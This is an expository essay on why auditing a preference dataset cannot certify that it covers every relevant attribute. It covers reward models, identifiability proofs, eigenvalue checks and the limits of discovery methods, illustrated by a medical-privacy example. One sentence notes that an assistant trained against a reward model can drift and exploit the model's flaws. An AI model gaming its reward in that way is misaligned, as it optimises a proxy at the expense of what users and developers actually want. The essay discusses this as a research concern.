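# Why no audit of a preference dataset can certify that it covers every relevant attribute

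## Preference datasets, reward models and the claim of complete coverage

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more candidate responses and a record of which one a judge preferred. Developers of AI assistants use these datasets to shape a language model's behavior after its initial training on large amounts of text. Usually, the developer first trains a reward model, which gives each response a score that predicts the judge's choice, and then trains the assistant to write responses that score well. Because the recorded choices strongly influence how the assistant behaves, researchers have begun to audit them for the properties of responses that judges favored or disfavored. Such an audit can reveal problems that nobody expected, but there is a fairly general argument that it can never show that the dataset covers every property people care about.

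Leading developers still collect human comparisons. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers.

### How a preference dataset is made

The process has three steps, which Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write as a product of three probability distributions (the bar means "given"):

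Pr(prompt) × Pr(response A, response B | prompt) × Pr(label | response A, response B, prompt)

Each example in a preference dataset starts with a prompt, often written by a human annotator. One or more language models then produce candidate responses, and different ways of doing this give quite different pairs. PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and contentious topics, draws its responses from 21 language models. For Community Alignment, another dataset, a single model wrote four candidates with "diverse values". A judge then marks the better response. The judge is usually a person, though *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, also lists AI feedback and automatic checkers as sources of labels.

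Developers ask for comparisons because most people find it easier to recognize a good answer than to write one. Lambert gives this reason in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, and cautions that the chosen response is only better than the alternatives shown, and that all of the responses may be wrong. Some interfaces let judges mark how strongly they prefer one response, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce this to a single bit before training, which records only which response the judge preferred.

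Liu, Shi and Sun's statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its title with Lambert's book, includes an example from PRISM. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered that as of its last update it was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The judge preferred the second answer, but the label records only that choice. The second answer is more up to date, longer and more cautious, and any of these differences could have decided the choice. The two answers are alike in many other ways. For instance, neither is rude, and neither reveals anything about a private person.

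### From choices to a score, and from the score to an assistant

To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), dominates current practice. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r, a single number, and that the judge's choice depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

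P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose response A has a reward of 1.5 and response B has a reward of 0.5. The gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that judges will pick A about 73 times in 100. With a gap of 2 it would predict about 88 times, and with equal rewards, 50. Rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73, because the formula uses only the gap. A reward is therefore meaningful only relative to the reward of another response to the same prompt.

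To build the reward model, a developer often takes a pretrained language model, removes its final layer and adds a component that outputs one number. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the example, the model assigned a probability of 0.73 to A and 0.27 to B, so the correction is nearly three times as strong, and in the opposite direction, if the judge picked B rather than A. Liu and colleagues also describe the simplest version, in which the reward is a weighted sum of numerical features of the response. The difference in reward between two responses is then a weighted sum of the differences in their features, so a feature with the same value in both responses contributes nothing, whatever its weight.

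The developer then uses the reward model to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. The assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective in Liu and colleagues is the average reward minus a penalty for drift, meaning the distance between the assistant's distribution of responses and that of the model it started as. The penalty is there because an assistant that drifts too far can exploit flaws in the reward model. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant on the choices directly, most notably with Direct Preference Optimization. These developers still depend on the same kind of record, so a gap in the comparisons is a problem for them too.

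### Attributes and audits

An attribute is any property of a response that can vary in degree, such as length, accuracy or respect for privacy. It is relevant if the people the system serves care about it, whether or not the dataset reflects it. A reward model combines all of these attributes into one score. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the things that affect this score, along with the annotator's culture and the interface they used. An audit is a procedure meant to separate these influences by examining a preference dataset and reporting which attributes differ between responses and which predict the choices.

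An audit can report only the attributes in its candidate vocabulary, which is the set of attributes it can express. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) compares chosen and rejected responses on just four attributes (length, toxicity, refusal and similarity in meaning) and finds little separation on any of them. Chosen responses average about 956 characters, for example, and rejected ones 940. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of language models acting as judges, uses a much longer list of 87 attributes in 14 families.

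Movva and colleagues look for attributes without a predefined list. They train a sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired responses. This small network breaks a complicated numerical representation into a few recurring components, which a language model then describes in words. The method can find attributes that no one would have thought to list. But the set of attributes is still finite, because they settled on 32 components per dataset, and they acknowledge that a short description rarely captures everything a component responds to.

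The same paper distinguishes measurable preferences from expressed ones. A preference is measurable if it concerns an attribute that differs within pairs, so that the choices could reveal it. It is expressed if the attribute predicts the recorded choices. Movva and colleagues give the example of whether a response emphasizes secular or traditional values. If the two responses in every pair emphasize the same values, labeling cannot show which kind the judges prefer. If some pairs set a secular response against a traditional one, the preference is measurable, and if one kind then wins more often than chance would explain, it is also expressed. An auditor can study measurable preferences before anyone labels the data, because measurability depends only on the responses.

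In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, the refusal rate is almost identical for chosen and rejected responses, at around 72 to 73%. This could be because judges did not care about refusals, or because the two responses in a pair nearly always both refused or both complied, so judges rarely had a choice between them. Distinguishing these explanations requires counting refusals within each pair, not just comparing averages.

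### Why anyone would want a certificate

Preference data are expensive, and outsiders rarely see them. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small, and writes that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them. In his lecture he adds that the link from data to a model's behavior "stays largely unaudited". A certificate that a dataset covers every relevant attribute would therefore be very useful. A developer could train hard against the reward model without worrying about missing attributes, and a customer or regulator could rely on the result without reading the data.

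The EU's AI Act also uses the word "complete". Article 10(3), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires the data used to train, validate and test a system to be relevant and sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and "complete in view ...". Recital 67, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, applies this to datasets "including the labels", which in a preference dataset record what people want. But because the Act requires only best efforts at completeness, relative to a purpose, a provider could satisfy this requirement without showing that no relevant attribute is missing. Article 10(2) is closer to what auditors can deliver, since it requires providers to state what the data are supposed to measure and to identify gaps that would prevent compliance.

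Article 10 covers only AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Some are systems for listed uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, though Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that not every system in those areas is high-risk. The others are systems in products that already fall under EU safety legislation. A chat assistant trained on preference data is outside Article 10 unless it belongs to one of these groups.

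The article also does not apply yet. It was due to apply to the listed uses on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. Technical standards are to spell out how a provider can comply, but only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its author has since updated. There is therefore no official test yet of what "complete" would require of a preference dataset.

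### What the thesis claims

The thesis is that no audit of a preference dataset can certify completeness, which means establishing from the audit's result alone that the dataset covers every relevant attribute. There are two reasons for this. First, the choices give no information about a constant attribute, one that takes the same value in both responses of every pair. Second, an audit cannot report an attribute outside its candidate vocabulary, whatever the data contain.

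An audit that finds no gap in a preference dataset shows that none exists only if the search would have found any gap there was. Whether there is a gap depends on the people the system serves as well as on the dataset, because their concerns determine which attributes are relevant, and the dataset does not contain a list of those concerns. The audit's own result cannot establish that the search would have found every gap. Other evidence can support that premise, such as a test in which someone plants a known gap and the auditor finds it. Such evidence may raise confidence considerably, but confidence is a matter of degree and depends on how good the search was, while a certificate is supposed to settle the question.

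If someone names an attribute in advance, an auditor can check whether it ever differs within pairs, so an audit can prove that a preference dataset is incomplete. An audit can also show that a dataset covers every attribute on a fixed list, though that assurance is only as good as the list. The claim here is only that, without such a list, an audit cannot certify that the dataset covers every relevant attribute.

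### Four situations an auditor can be in

Suppose a developer is building an assistant that gives medical advice and has 10,000 pairs of responses. In one prompt, a man writes that his sister, who works in the same office as him, has just learned she has epilepsy. He asks what to do if she has a seizure at work. A response could tell him to inform all their colleagues, or to ask her first which colleagues she wants to tell. These responses differ in respect for privacy, which we assume the assistant's future users care about.

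Perhaps the two responses in a pair never differ on privacy. Both responses to the man tell him to inform the office. In another pair, about a friend's medication, both advise discretion. The judges pick whichever response is clearer or more accurate. Since they never choose between a discreet response and an indiscreet one, their choices show no preference about privacy. Someone reading the dataset might well conclude that it covers the subject anyway, because it contains many responses of each kind.

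Now suppose the responses differ on privacy in 900 of the pairs, the judges mostly favor discretion, and the auditor checks only length, toxicity, refusal and similarity. A reward model can learn the preference for discretion from this data, but the auditor's report has no entry for it. The auditor could even mistake it for a different preference. If advising the man to ask his sister first takes an extra sentence, the discreet responses will be longer, and the auditor will report a slight preference for longer responses.

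Adding privacy to the list does not help much if only six pairs differ on it. If the judges chose the discreet response in five of the six, the auditor still could not tell whether they cared about privacy, because coin flips would pick that response at least as often about one time in nine. Auditors also set minimum frequencies. When Movva and colleagues compared preferences across datasets, they left out any feature that occurred in less than 5% of a dataset, which for 10,000 pairs means fewer than 500. An attribute can fall below such a minimum and still matter. Privacy, for example, is most at stake in medical questions that involve a third person, and most medical questions do not.

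In the remaining situation, the auditor's vocabulary includes privacy, and the auditor finds 900 pairs that differ on it and reports that the discreet response won 630 of them. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) reports a similar result for a real reward model. It describes an internal feature that tracks ethical considerations, "including themes of privacy, respect, and responsible communication", and that is more active on the responses people prefer. Because the description groups privacy with respect and responsible communication, it is hard to tell how much of the effect is due to privacy. An auditor who succeeds in measuring privacy also learns nothing from that about the next attribute, such as whether the advice suits someone who cannot afford a specialist.

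When an audit report does not mention privacy, the reader cannot tell whether the paired responses never differed on privacy or the audit's vocabulary had no term for it. If only the term was missing, adding it is enough to reveal a preference already present in the choices. If the responses never differed on privacy, the existing choices contain no information about that preference, so the developer has to generate new pairs that do differ and pay judges to compare them.

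## Attributes that never differ between the compared responses

Choices carry no information about an attribute that never differs between the compared responses, and more data of the same kind does not help. The proof is easiest to follow when the reward is a weighted sum of attributes.

### A proof with three attributes

Write f(A) for the list of response A's attribute scores and w for the list of weights the judges put on those attributes. The reward is r(A) = w·f(A), where the dot means that each score is multiplied by its weight and the results are added. The Bradley–Terry model then gives

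P(A preferred to B) = σ(w·f(A) − w·f(B)) = σ(w·d), where d = f(A) − f(B)

If the privacy entry of d is zero in every pair, changing the privacy weight does not change any prediction. Liu and colleagues state the general rule that pairwise comparisons can identify only the directions of the weights that affect reward differences.

In the medical assistant example, suppose we score each response on accuracy, length and privacy, in that order, and the judges' true weights are (2, 0.5, 3), so privacy matters most to them. The dataset contains three kinds of pair. Response A is one unit more accurate than B in the first kind, one unit longer in the second, and one unit more accurate but one unit shorter in the third. The two responses never differ on privacy. The table gives the probability that a judge picks A, first under the true weights and then under two rival sets of weights.

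| Difference (accuracy, length, privacy) | True weights (2, 0.5, 3) | Rival (2, 0.5, 0) | Rival (2, 0.5, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| (1, −1, 0) | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| New pair: (0.5, 0, −1) | 0.119 | 0.731 | 0.982 |

The three sets of weights give the same prediction for every pair in the dataset. With a million such pairs instead of a thousand, a developer would estimate the weights on accuracy and length more precisely but would still have no reason to prefer a privacy weight of 3 to 0 or −3.

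The last row shows a kind of pair that the dataset lacks. Response A gives slightly better first aid for a seizure but tells the man to inform the whole office about his sister's epilepsy. The judges would pick Response A about 12 times in 100. A reward model that ignores privacy predicts 73, and one that rewards indiscretion predicts 98. The choices in the dataset rule out neither model, so something else must determine the privacy weight, such as the language model from which the reward model starts.

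The proof also works for reward functions that are not weighted sums. Let r be any reward function, such as a large neural network, and let h be any function of the privacy score alone. If the two responses in every pair have the same privacy score, adding h raises or lowers both rewards by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. Therefore r and r + h fit the choices equally well.

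The sigmoid is not essential either. Economists have long used similar models for choices such as commuting by car or bus, and their standard rule is that only differences in utility matter. *Chapter 3 Static Discrete Choice Models*, an econometrics text, notes that adding the same constant to every option's utility leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, whatever distribution the economist assumes for unobserved influences.

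### The same gap as a zero eigenvalue

An auditor can detect this problem from the differences alone, without looking at the labels. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study a matrix that is the average, over all pairs, of d times its own transpose. Each entry is the average product of two attributes' differences. If the three kinds of pair in the example are equally common, the rows of the matrix are

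(2/3, −1/3, 0), (−1/3, 2/3, 0), (0, 0, 0)

Each eigenvalue of this matrix is the average squared difference between paired responses along one direction, meaning one mixture of attributes. The eigenvalues are 1, 1/3 and 0, and the 0 corresponds to the direction (0, 0, 1), which is privacy alone.

The main estimation result in Zhu and colleagues guarantees that the error in the estimated weights shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs. This error is the square root of e·Σe, where e is the list of errors in the weights and Σ is this same matrix. A reward model with a privacy weight of −3 instead of 3 has e = (0, 0, −6). Its measured error is zero, so it satisfies the guarantee.

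Zhu and colleagues also give a version in which every direction counts at least a little. For the privacy weight, that version's bound never falls below a multiple of B, the maximum size of the weights, which the researcher assumes before collecting data. So even unlimited data can't make the bound tighter than that assumption.

Adding a constraint can force a unique answer. Zhu and colleagues require the weights to sum to zero, which is sensible when each response to a prompt has its own weight, because raising all the rewards equally changes nothing. In the medical example, the same constraint would set the privacy weight to −2.5, since the other two weights add up to 2.5. That value would be badly wrong and would come entirely from the constraint.

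### Attributes that vary between pairs but cancel within them

The arithmetic is the same when privacy varies from one pair to another. Suppose both responses in one pair have a privacy score of 0, and both responses in another have a score of 1. In each pair, A is one unit more accurate than B. Under the true weights, the rewards are 2 and 0 in the first pair and 5 and 3 in the second. The gap is 2 in both pairs, so the judges pick A equally often in each.

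Econometricians have the same problem with facts about the person choosing. A commuter's income is the same whether she takes the car or the bus, so her choices can show only whether income makes the car more attractive relative to the bus, not what income is worth to her. The documentation for the statistics package Stata therefore specifies, for each such variable, one fewer coefficient than there are alternatives.

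The commuter example also shows an exception, because an attribute that never differs within pairs can still change how much judges care about one that does. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, argue that this is usual for properties of the prompt. For example, a summary should ideally be more concise than a piece of creative writing, so the type of task influences choices even though both responses share it. The task's effect cancels only to the extent that it adds the same amount to both rewards.

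The same could happen with privacy. Suppose judges dislike length more when both responses are indiscreet, because a longer response then discloses more. An auditor could measure this interaction by comparing their choices in discreet pairs with those in indiscreet pairs. But the choices would still not show whether the judges prefer discretion. Both responses in a pair have the same privacy score, so adding any function of that score to the reward leaves every choice probability unchanged. A constant attribute can therefore leave a trace in the choices, but they cannot reveal its own contribution to the reward, which a developer needs to know when the assistant has to choose between a discreet answer and an indiscreet one.

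Rating each response separately would avoid the cancellation, because judges could give the discreet pair higher marks than the indiscreet pair. A finer scale for comparing two responses would still measure only the difference between them, so the shared attribute would still cancel.

### Attributes that always move together

Checking that each attribute varies within pairs is not enough, because two attributes may always vary together. Suppose that protecting privacy always takes extra words, and that the difference in length between two responses always equals their difference in privacy. The choices then determine only the sum of the two weights. If the true weights are 0.5 on length and 3 on privacy, then weights of 3.5 and 0, or 5 and −1.5, fit the choices equally well because they also add up to 3.5.

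If two responses are equally long but one is more discreet, the true weights predict that judges will choose the more discreet one about 95 times in 100, while the second set predicts 50 and the third 18. Neither attribute is constant, so an auditor who checked them separately would find nothing wrong. The matrix shows the problem because it has a zero eigenvalue in the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount. It also shows dependences among three or more attributes, which a table of pairwise correlations can miss.

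In practice, attributes are rarely perfectly correlated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when they nearly are, using UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback that includes scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated preference labels from a known reward that gave truthfulness a weight of 1/4 and following instructions a weight of 3/4. They then trained reward models on selections of the data with different degrees of correlation between the two scores, and tested each model both on new examples like its training data and on examples where the correlation was negative.

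With no correlation in training, accuracy was 69.3% on the familiar kind of example and 64.5% on the reversed kind. With a correlation of 0.9, it was 67.6% and 57.8%. The gap roughly doubled, from 4.8 to 9.8 points, but correlation does not explain all of it, because some gap existed without any correlation. Accuracy on familiar examples fell by only 1.7 points, so a developer who tested only on held-out data from the same source would have seen little sign of the problem. The correlation between these two scores in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, close to the experiment's middle setting of 0.6, where the models scored 67.8% and 59.7%.

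Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that this is a statistical difficulty, because a model with enough data could separate any two attributes that sometimes diverge. Separating them is impossible only when they are perfectly correlated.

### Attributes that rarely differ

An attribute that differs in only a few pairs also leaves little data for estimating its weight. Zhu and colleagues give the variance of the estimated weights in large samples as the inverse of the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine a weight. In the Bradley–Terry model, a pair in which the attribute differs by d adds p(1 − p)d² to the information about its weight, where p is the probability that the judge picks A. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, a one-unit difference adds at most 1/4, and a pair with no difference adds nothing.

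If only 100 of 100,000 pairs differ on privacy, each by one unit, the information about the privacy weight is at most 25, so the standard error is at least 1/√25, or 0.2. This lower bound would be 0.006 if all 100,000 pairs differed by one unit, and 2 if only one did.

Even that figure understates the uncertainty from a single pair. Whichever response the judge chose, a more extreme privacy weight makes the choice more probable, so the best-fitting weight is infinite. The figure of 0.2 is also a minimum, because each pair provides less information when judges nearly always agree. With a true weight of 3 and responses otherwise equal, judges pick the discreet response 95% of the time, and the standard error from 100 pairs is about 0.47.

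A hundred pairs are still enough to detect a weight of 3, but too few to detect a weight of 0.3. At 0.3, judges would pick the discreet response about 57 times in 100, which could easily happen by chance. The other 99,900 pairs add little because they only help estimate the weights on accuracy and length.

The developer would need 1,600 pairs that differ on privacy to bring the minimum standard error down to 0.05. If one ordinary pair in a thousand differs on privacy, the developer would have to collect 1.6 million ordinary pairs. It would be much cheaper to write 1,600 pairs that differ on privacy by design, and writing pairs is the only option for an attribute that never differs within ordinary pairs.

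### What unlimited data would settle

In this situation, reward-learning researchers call the reward function partially identifiable, meaning that several reward functions would produce exactly the same data, even with infinitely many observations. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity about the reward function remains with each of several kinds of data.

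In one theoretical analysis, an agent moves through a series of states and receives a reward for each step, and judges compare complete sequences of steps. The analysis assumes unlimited comparisons between all possible sequences and judges who choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Even then, the comparisons don't fully determine the rewards. Reward can be moved between steps in a way that changes every sequence's total by the same amount, and this constant cancels when sequences are compared. The reward for a step the agent can never reach can also have any value. An attribute that never differs between the compared responses is much like an unreachable step, because the comparisons don't determine its reward. Real conditions are far less favorable than these assumptions, since a preference dataset contains only a few of the possible responses to each prompt.

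Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, define identifiability in terms of data that are both infinite and exhaustive. A dataset can grow forever without becoming exhaustive if the process that generates the responses never pairs a discreet answer with an indiscreet one. Knox and colleagues also prove that, under the usual assumption that people compare total rewards, even exhaustive data can fail to identify a reward function equivalent to the one behind the choices, for example when judges make no random errors.

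In the medical example, the judges' errors help reveal how much each attribute weighs. If the judges always picked the better response, the three kinds of pair would show only that accuracy and length both count in a response's favor and that accuracy counts for more. The sizes of the weights can be worked out from how often the judges make the less likely choice, which is 12 times in 100 for accuracy and 38 for length. No pattern of errors can reveal the weight of privacy, because privacy affects none of these frequencies.

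Skalse and colleagues call ambiguity about the reward function tolerable for a given application if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result there. An assistant that only ever chose between equally discreet responses would behave identically with a privacy weight of 3, 0 or −3. Ambiguity can do harm when the reward model has to score responses that differ in ways the training pairs did not. Skalse and colleagues conclude that no guarantee is possible when the new setting allows very different states, because the learned reward will then mostly reflect the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favor some solutions over others.

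Adding another kind of data can help. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources always reduces the ambiguity if each resolves something the other leaves ambiguous. But most of the sources they examined leave similar things ambiguous, at least within a single environment. Watching what people do, instead of asking them to compare, does not solve the problem in general. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that people can have several reasons for the same action, and they expect this ambiguity to be irreducible. For privacy, a useful second source would include situations where people must choose between discretion and indiscretion.

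### Variation as a condition of causal inference

Statisticians who estimate the effects of medical treatments have a similar requirement, called positivity, that every kind of patient must have some chance of receiving each treatment. If no patient over 80 ever received a drug, statisticians cannot learn from the records how it affects that age group. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply positivity to preference data by treating the prompt and the two responses as the treatment and the judge's choice as the outcome.

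Taken literally, positivity would require every possible prompt and pair of responses to have some chance of appearing, and no finite dataset could include more than a tiny fraction of them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace it with latent positivity, which applies to the underlying factors that influence the reward. Every combination of values of these factors, across the prompt and both responses, must have a nonzero probability. A constant attribute violates this condition. If discretion is constant, for example, a discreet response has zero probability of being paired with an indiscreet one.

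The missing combination can also involve the judges. In HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, judges assessed one set of prompts for helpfulness and a different set for harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested three reward models on the missing combinations, helpfulness judgments on the harmlessness prompts and vice versa, using artificial labels made by other researchers. When each aim was paired with only one set of prompts in training, as in the original dataset, all three models scored just under 55%, barely better than guessing. Accuracy improved as training included more examples that broke this pairing.

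Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that latent positivity is sufficient but not strictly necessary for learning the preferences. The medical example confirms this, since three kinds of pair are enough to identify the weights on accuracy and length even though many combinations of the two never appear. The assumption of a weighted sum lets the developer infer preferences for the missing combinations, but it doesn't reveal the weight on privacy. To learn that weight, the developer needs either some variation in privacy or a further assumption that ties the weight to something the choices reveal.

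### A recovery method "with guarantees"

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is possible to recover the hidden factors behind people's preferences and separate them from misleading ones such as length. If this worked in general, a developer might not need to worry about which attributes differ between the compared responses.

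Their first theorem covers the case where someone has already named the misleading property and can measure it. It assumes that this property has a rich influence on the text, meaning that any event that depends on the misleading factors becomes more or less likely as the property changes. The method can then extract everything in the text that is independent of the property. This may well include privacy, but the reward model still has to learn from the judges' choices how much weight to give each extracted factor. If the judges never compared responses that differed in privacy, its weight is as undetermined as before.

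The second theorem relies on differences between judges instead of a named property. Each judge's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors. The theorem assumes that the factors vary enough across responses, and the weights enough across judges, to span every dimension. To conclude that the recovered factors are the right ones, Ng and colleagues also assume that every judge cares about all of the genuine factors and that no misleading factor influences every judge. They note that it is generally impossible to recover a factor that people ignore. The theorem recovers a scrambled version of the shared factors, which contains the right information but has no separate entries for accuracy or privacy.

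The second theorem also treats the judges' rewards as the data, whereas a preference dataset contains only choices between responses. An attribute such as privacy can vary widely across responses, as the theorem requires, yet never differ within a pair. For choices, the theorem would have to assume that the differences between paired responses span every dimension, which a constant attribute rules out. Ng and colleagues' guarantees therefore do not contradict the argument about constant attributes, because they assume variation that such a dataset lacks.

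### What an auditor can still check

An auditor can still check attributes that someone has named. After scoring every response on each of them, the auditor can compute the matrix from the earlier example and examine its eigenvalues. A zero eigenvalue means that an attribute never differs or that several always change together, and a very small one means that some difference is rare. Random scoring errors can make a constant attribute appear to vary slightly, so reading some of the pairs whose scores differ is a useful check.

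Developers can use the same calculation to decide which comparisons to add. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing ones whose differences the existing data cover poorly, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar likewise recommend that developers deliberately vary the factors they want to learn about.

An auditor could search a language model's internal representation for neglected attributes instead of starting from a list, but somebody would still have to work out what the results mean and put it into words to tell which ones matter. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's language model, this representation has 4,096 numbers per response, according to Liu and colleagues. The auditor would look for empty directions in this space, meaning those along which paired responses never differ. Some of them might correspond to neglected attributes, but any dataset with fewer than 4,096 pairs always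 leaves some directions empty. Zhu and colleagues also expect meaningful text to occupy only a small part of such a space, so many of the empty directions would correspond to nothing that anyone could write.

An attribute that never differs between the compared responses therefore undermines certification only when the auditor has not listed it. Suppose the auditor of the medical dataset had listed accuracy and length but had not thought of privacy. The matrix would then have two rows, (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3), with eigenvalues of 1 and 1/3. Both are well above zero, so the dataset would pass.

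## Attributes the auditor has not thought of

Adding privacy to the list would fix that audit of the medical dataset, but the audit could still miss another relevant attribute. A longer list makes this less likely but cannot rule it out, because the dataset does not determine which attributes matter to people.

### The argument in steps

The first three statements are premises, and the other two follow from them.

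1. An audit's report depends only on the dataset and the audit's candidate vocabulary.
2. Whether an attribute is relevant depends on what the people the system serves care about, and the dataset does not settle what that is.
3. A report certifies completeness only if it could not have come out the same while a relevant attribute was missing.
4. The same report can come out whether or not a relevant attribute is missing (from 1 and 2).
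5. No report certifies completeness (from 3 and 4).

To see how step 4 works, suppose a developer sells one medical assistant in two countries. Specialist visits are free in the first country, but patients in the second have to pay for them, and many can't afford to. The developer trained the assistant on a single preference dataset, in which the two responses to each prompt recommend equally expensive care. The auditor's vocabulary consists of accuracy and length, and the auditor reports that both attributes differ within pairs and predict the choices.

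If patients in the first country care only about accuracy and length, the dataset is complete for them. Patients in the second country also care whether they can afford to follow the advice, so for them the dataset lacks a relevant attribute. The dataset and the report are the same for both countries, so the report can't show which country's patients the dataset is adequate for.

Adding affordability to the vocabulary would not fix this. The report would then list the cost of the recommended care as an attribute that never differs within pairs, but it would do so for both countries. A reader would still have to know who pays for specialists to tell whether this is a gap. Any finite dataset has many constant attributes. In this one, perhaps no response is in verse or mentions the patient's pets. An auditor with an unlimited vocabulary would produce an endless list of such attributes and would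 need to know something about the patients to pick out the ones that matter.

The second premise is reasonable even though the judges' choices are evidence of what people value. Those choices are evidence only about attributes that differ within pairs, and only about the judges, who in this example might all live in the first country.

The report could also stay the same if some pairs did set cheaper care against more expensive care. An auditor who checked only accuracy and length could still overlook the judges' preference, as in the earlier case of the 900 pairs that differed on privacy.

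### Billions of patterns, most of them meaningless

An auditor's list can cover only a small fraction of the possible attributes. In any one pair, response A has more of an attribute than response B, less of it, or the same amount. Over 20 pairs, an attribute therefore produces one of 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible patterns. Each attribute on the list produces one pattern, so a list of m attributes covers at most m patterns. The 87 attributes in *JudgeProfile* would cover at most one pattern in 40 million. An auditor can also combine attributes, for example by adding accuracy to length, but each combination counts as one more attribute on the list. Every additional pair triples the number of possible patterns, which has 4,772 digits for 10,000 pairs.

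About a million (2^20) of the 3.5 billion patterns fit the judges' choices perfectly, meaning that the chosen response never has less of the attribute than the rejected one. One of these patterns consists of 20 ties. Every constant attribute has that pattern, so an auditor cannot use it to distinguish affordability from the absence of verse.

The strongest reply is that almost all of these patterns mean nothing to anyone. A pattern picked at random might have A ahead in the first pair, behind in the next two, level in the fourth, and so on, with no discernible theme. Probably no language has a word for such a property, and nobody would care about it if one did. People care about comparatively few properties and can usually name them.

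This is a good reply to the count, which shows how many patterns a list leaves out but not how many of those matter. If an auditor knew that patients have exactly 200 concerns and had listed them all, checking those 200 could establish that the dataset was complete. But the auditor would have to learn this from patients, doctors and records of complaints, because the 20 pairs are equally compatible with 200 concerns and with 201. The auditor therefore assumes that human concerns are few and nameable, and the audit does not test that assumption. Even if the assumption is true, the auditor may not have named every concern. The auditor of the medical dataset left out privacy, even though "privacy" is an ordinary word.

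An auditor could avoid leaving anything out by using a very general category, such as "everything else that matters to patients". *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, an article in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, describes a similar problem in the study of human origins. Humans evolved in Africa, elsewhere, both or neither. These options cover every possibility, but genetic data have led researchers to replace them with a spectrum of theories about how much various archaic populations contributed. The original categories were too general for a fair comparison. The auditor's category has the same weakness. If one response is more discreet and the other more affordable, the two may get the same score on "everything else", and the report will then show no difference between them.

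### Methods that find their own attributes

Some discovery methods need no handwritten list, but they still have a vocabulary. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), a study of recommender systems, sets out the equations for a common type of sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues trained on preference data. Its input is a list of numbers, x, with which a larger model represents an item. From x the autoencoder computes N activations, one for each feature:

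a = ReLU(Wᵀ(x − b))

Here W and b are numbers the network learns, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The network keeps the K largest activations, sets the rest to zero and computes an approximation of x from what remains. The researcher chooses N and K in advance.

If the larger model gives two responses the same x, no feature can distinguish them. Even when x differs, the network may never develop a feature for the difference. It has a limited number of features and is trained to reconstruct accurately, and missing a distinction that arises in only a few responses adds little to the total error.

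The passages used to name features also limit which attributes an audit can identify. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, for example, ran its reward model on a single benchmark, RM-Bench, and collected the passages that activated each feature. GPT-4o then described each feature from those passages. If none of them had concerned the cost of care, GPT-4o would have had no basis for describing any feature as sensitive to cost, even one that was.

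*SparseRM* (2025) took feature descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public catalog of such features. For a dataset about truthfulness, it retrieved the ten most prominent features. Four of them concern whether a statement is correct, including one labeled "WRONG, untrue remarks" and another labeled "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". A reader can't tell from a top-ten list what the lower-ranked features are.

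These vocabularies are far larger than any list an auditor would write by hand. One feature in *SparseRM* is numbered 86,761. Even 100,000 features would cover at most one in 35,000 of the patterns for 20 pairs, but that comparison is probably too pessimistic, because the features come from language models trained on human writing and so are more likely than random patterns to match things people care about. An auditor can't tell how much more likely from the preference dataset, because that depends on the language models and on people.

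### Unconceived alternatives

Philosophers of science have debated a similar problem for decades. Scientists often list the possible explanations of something, rule out all but one and accept that one. This method, called eliminative inference, is reliable only if the list includes the true explanation. In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that in fundamental science the list often left it out. He described scientists who became confident of a theory by elimination but had never considered serious alternatives that others later proposed.

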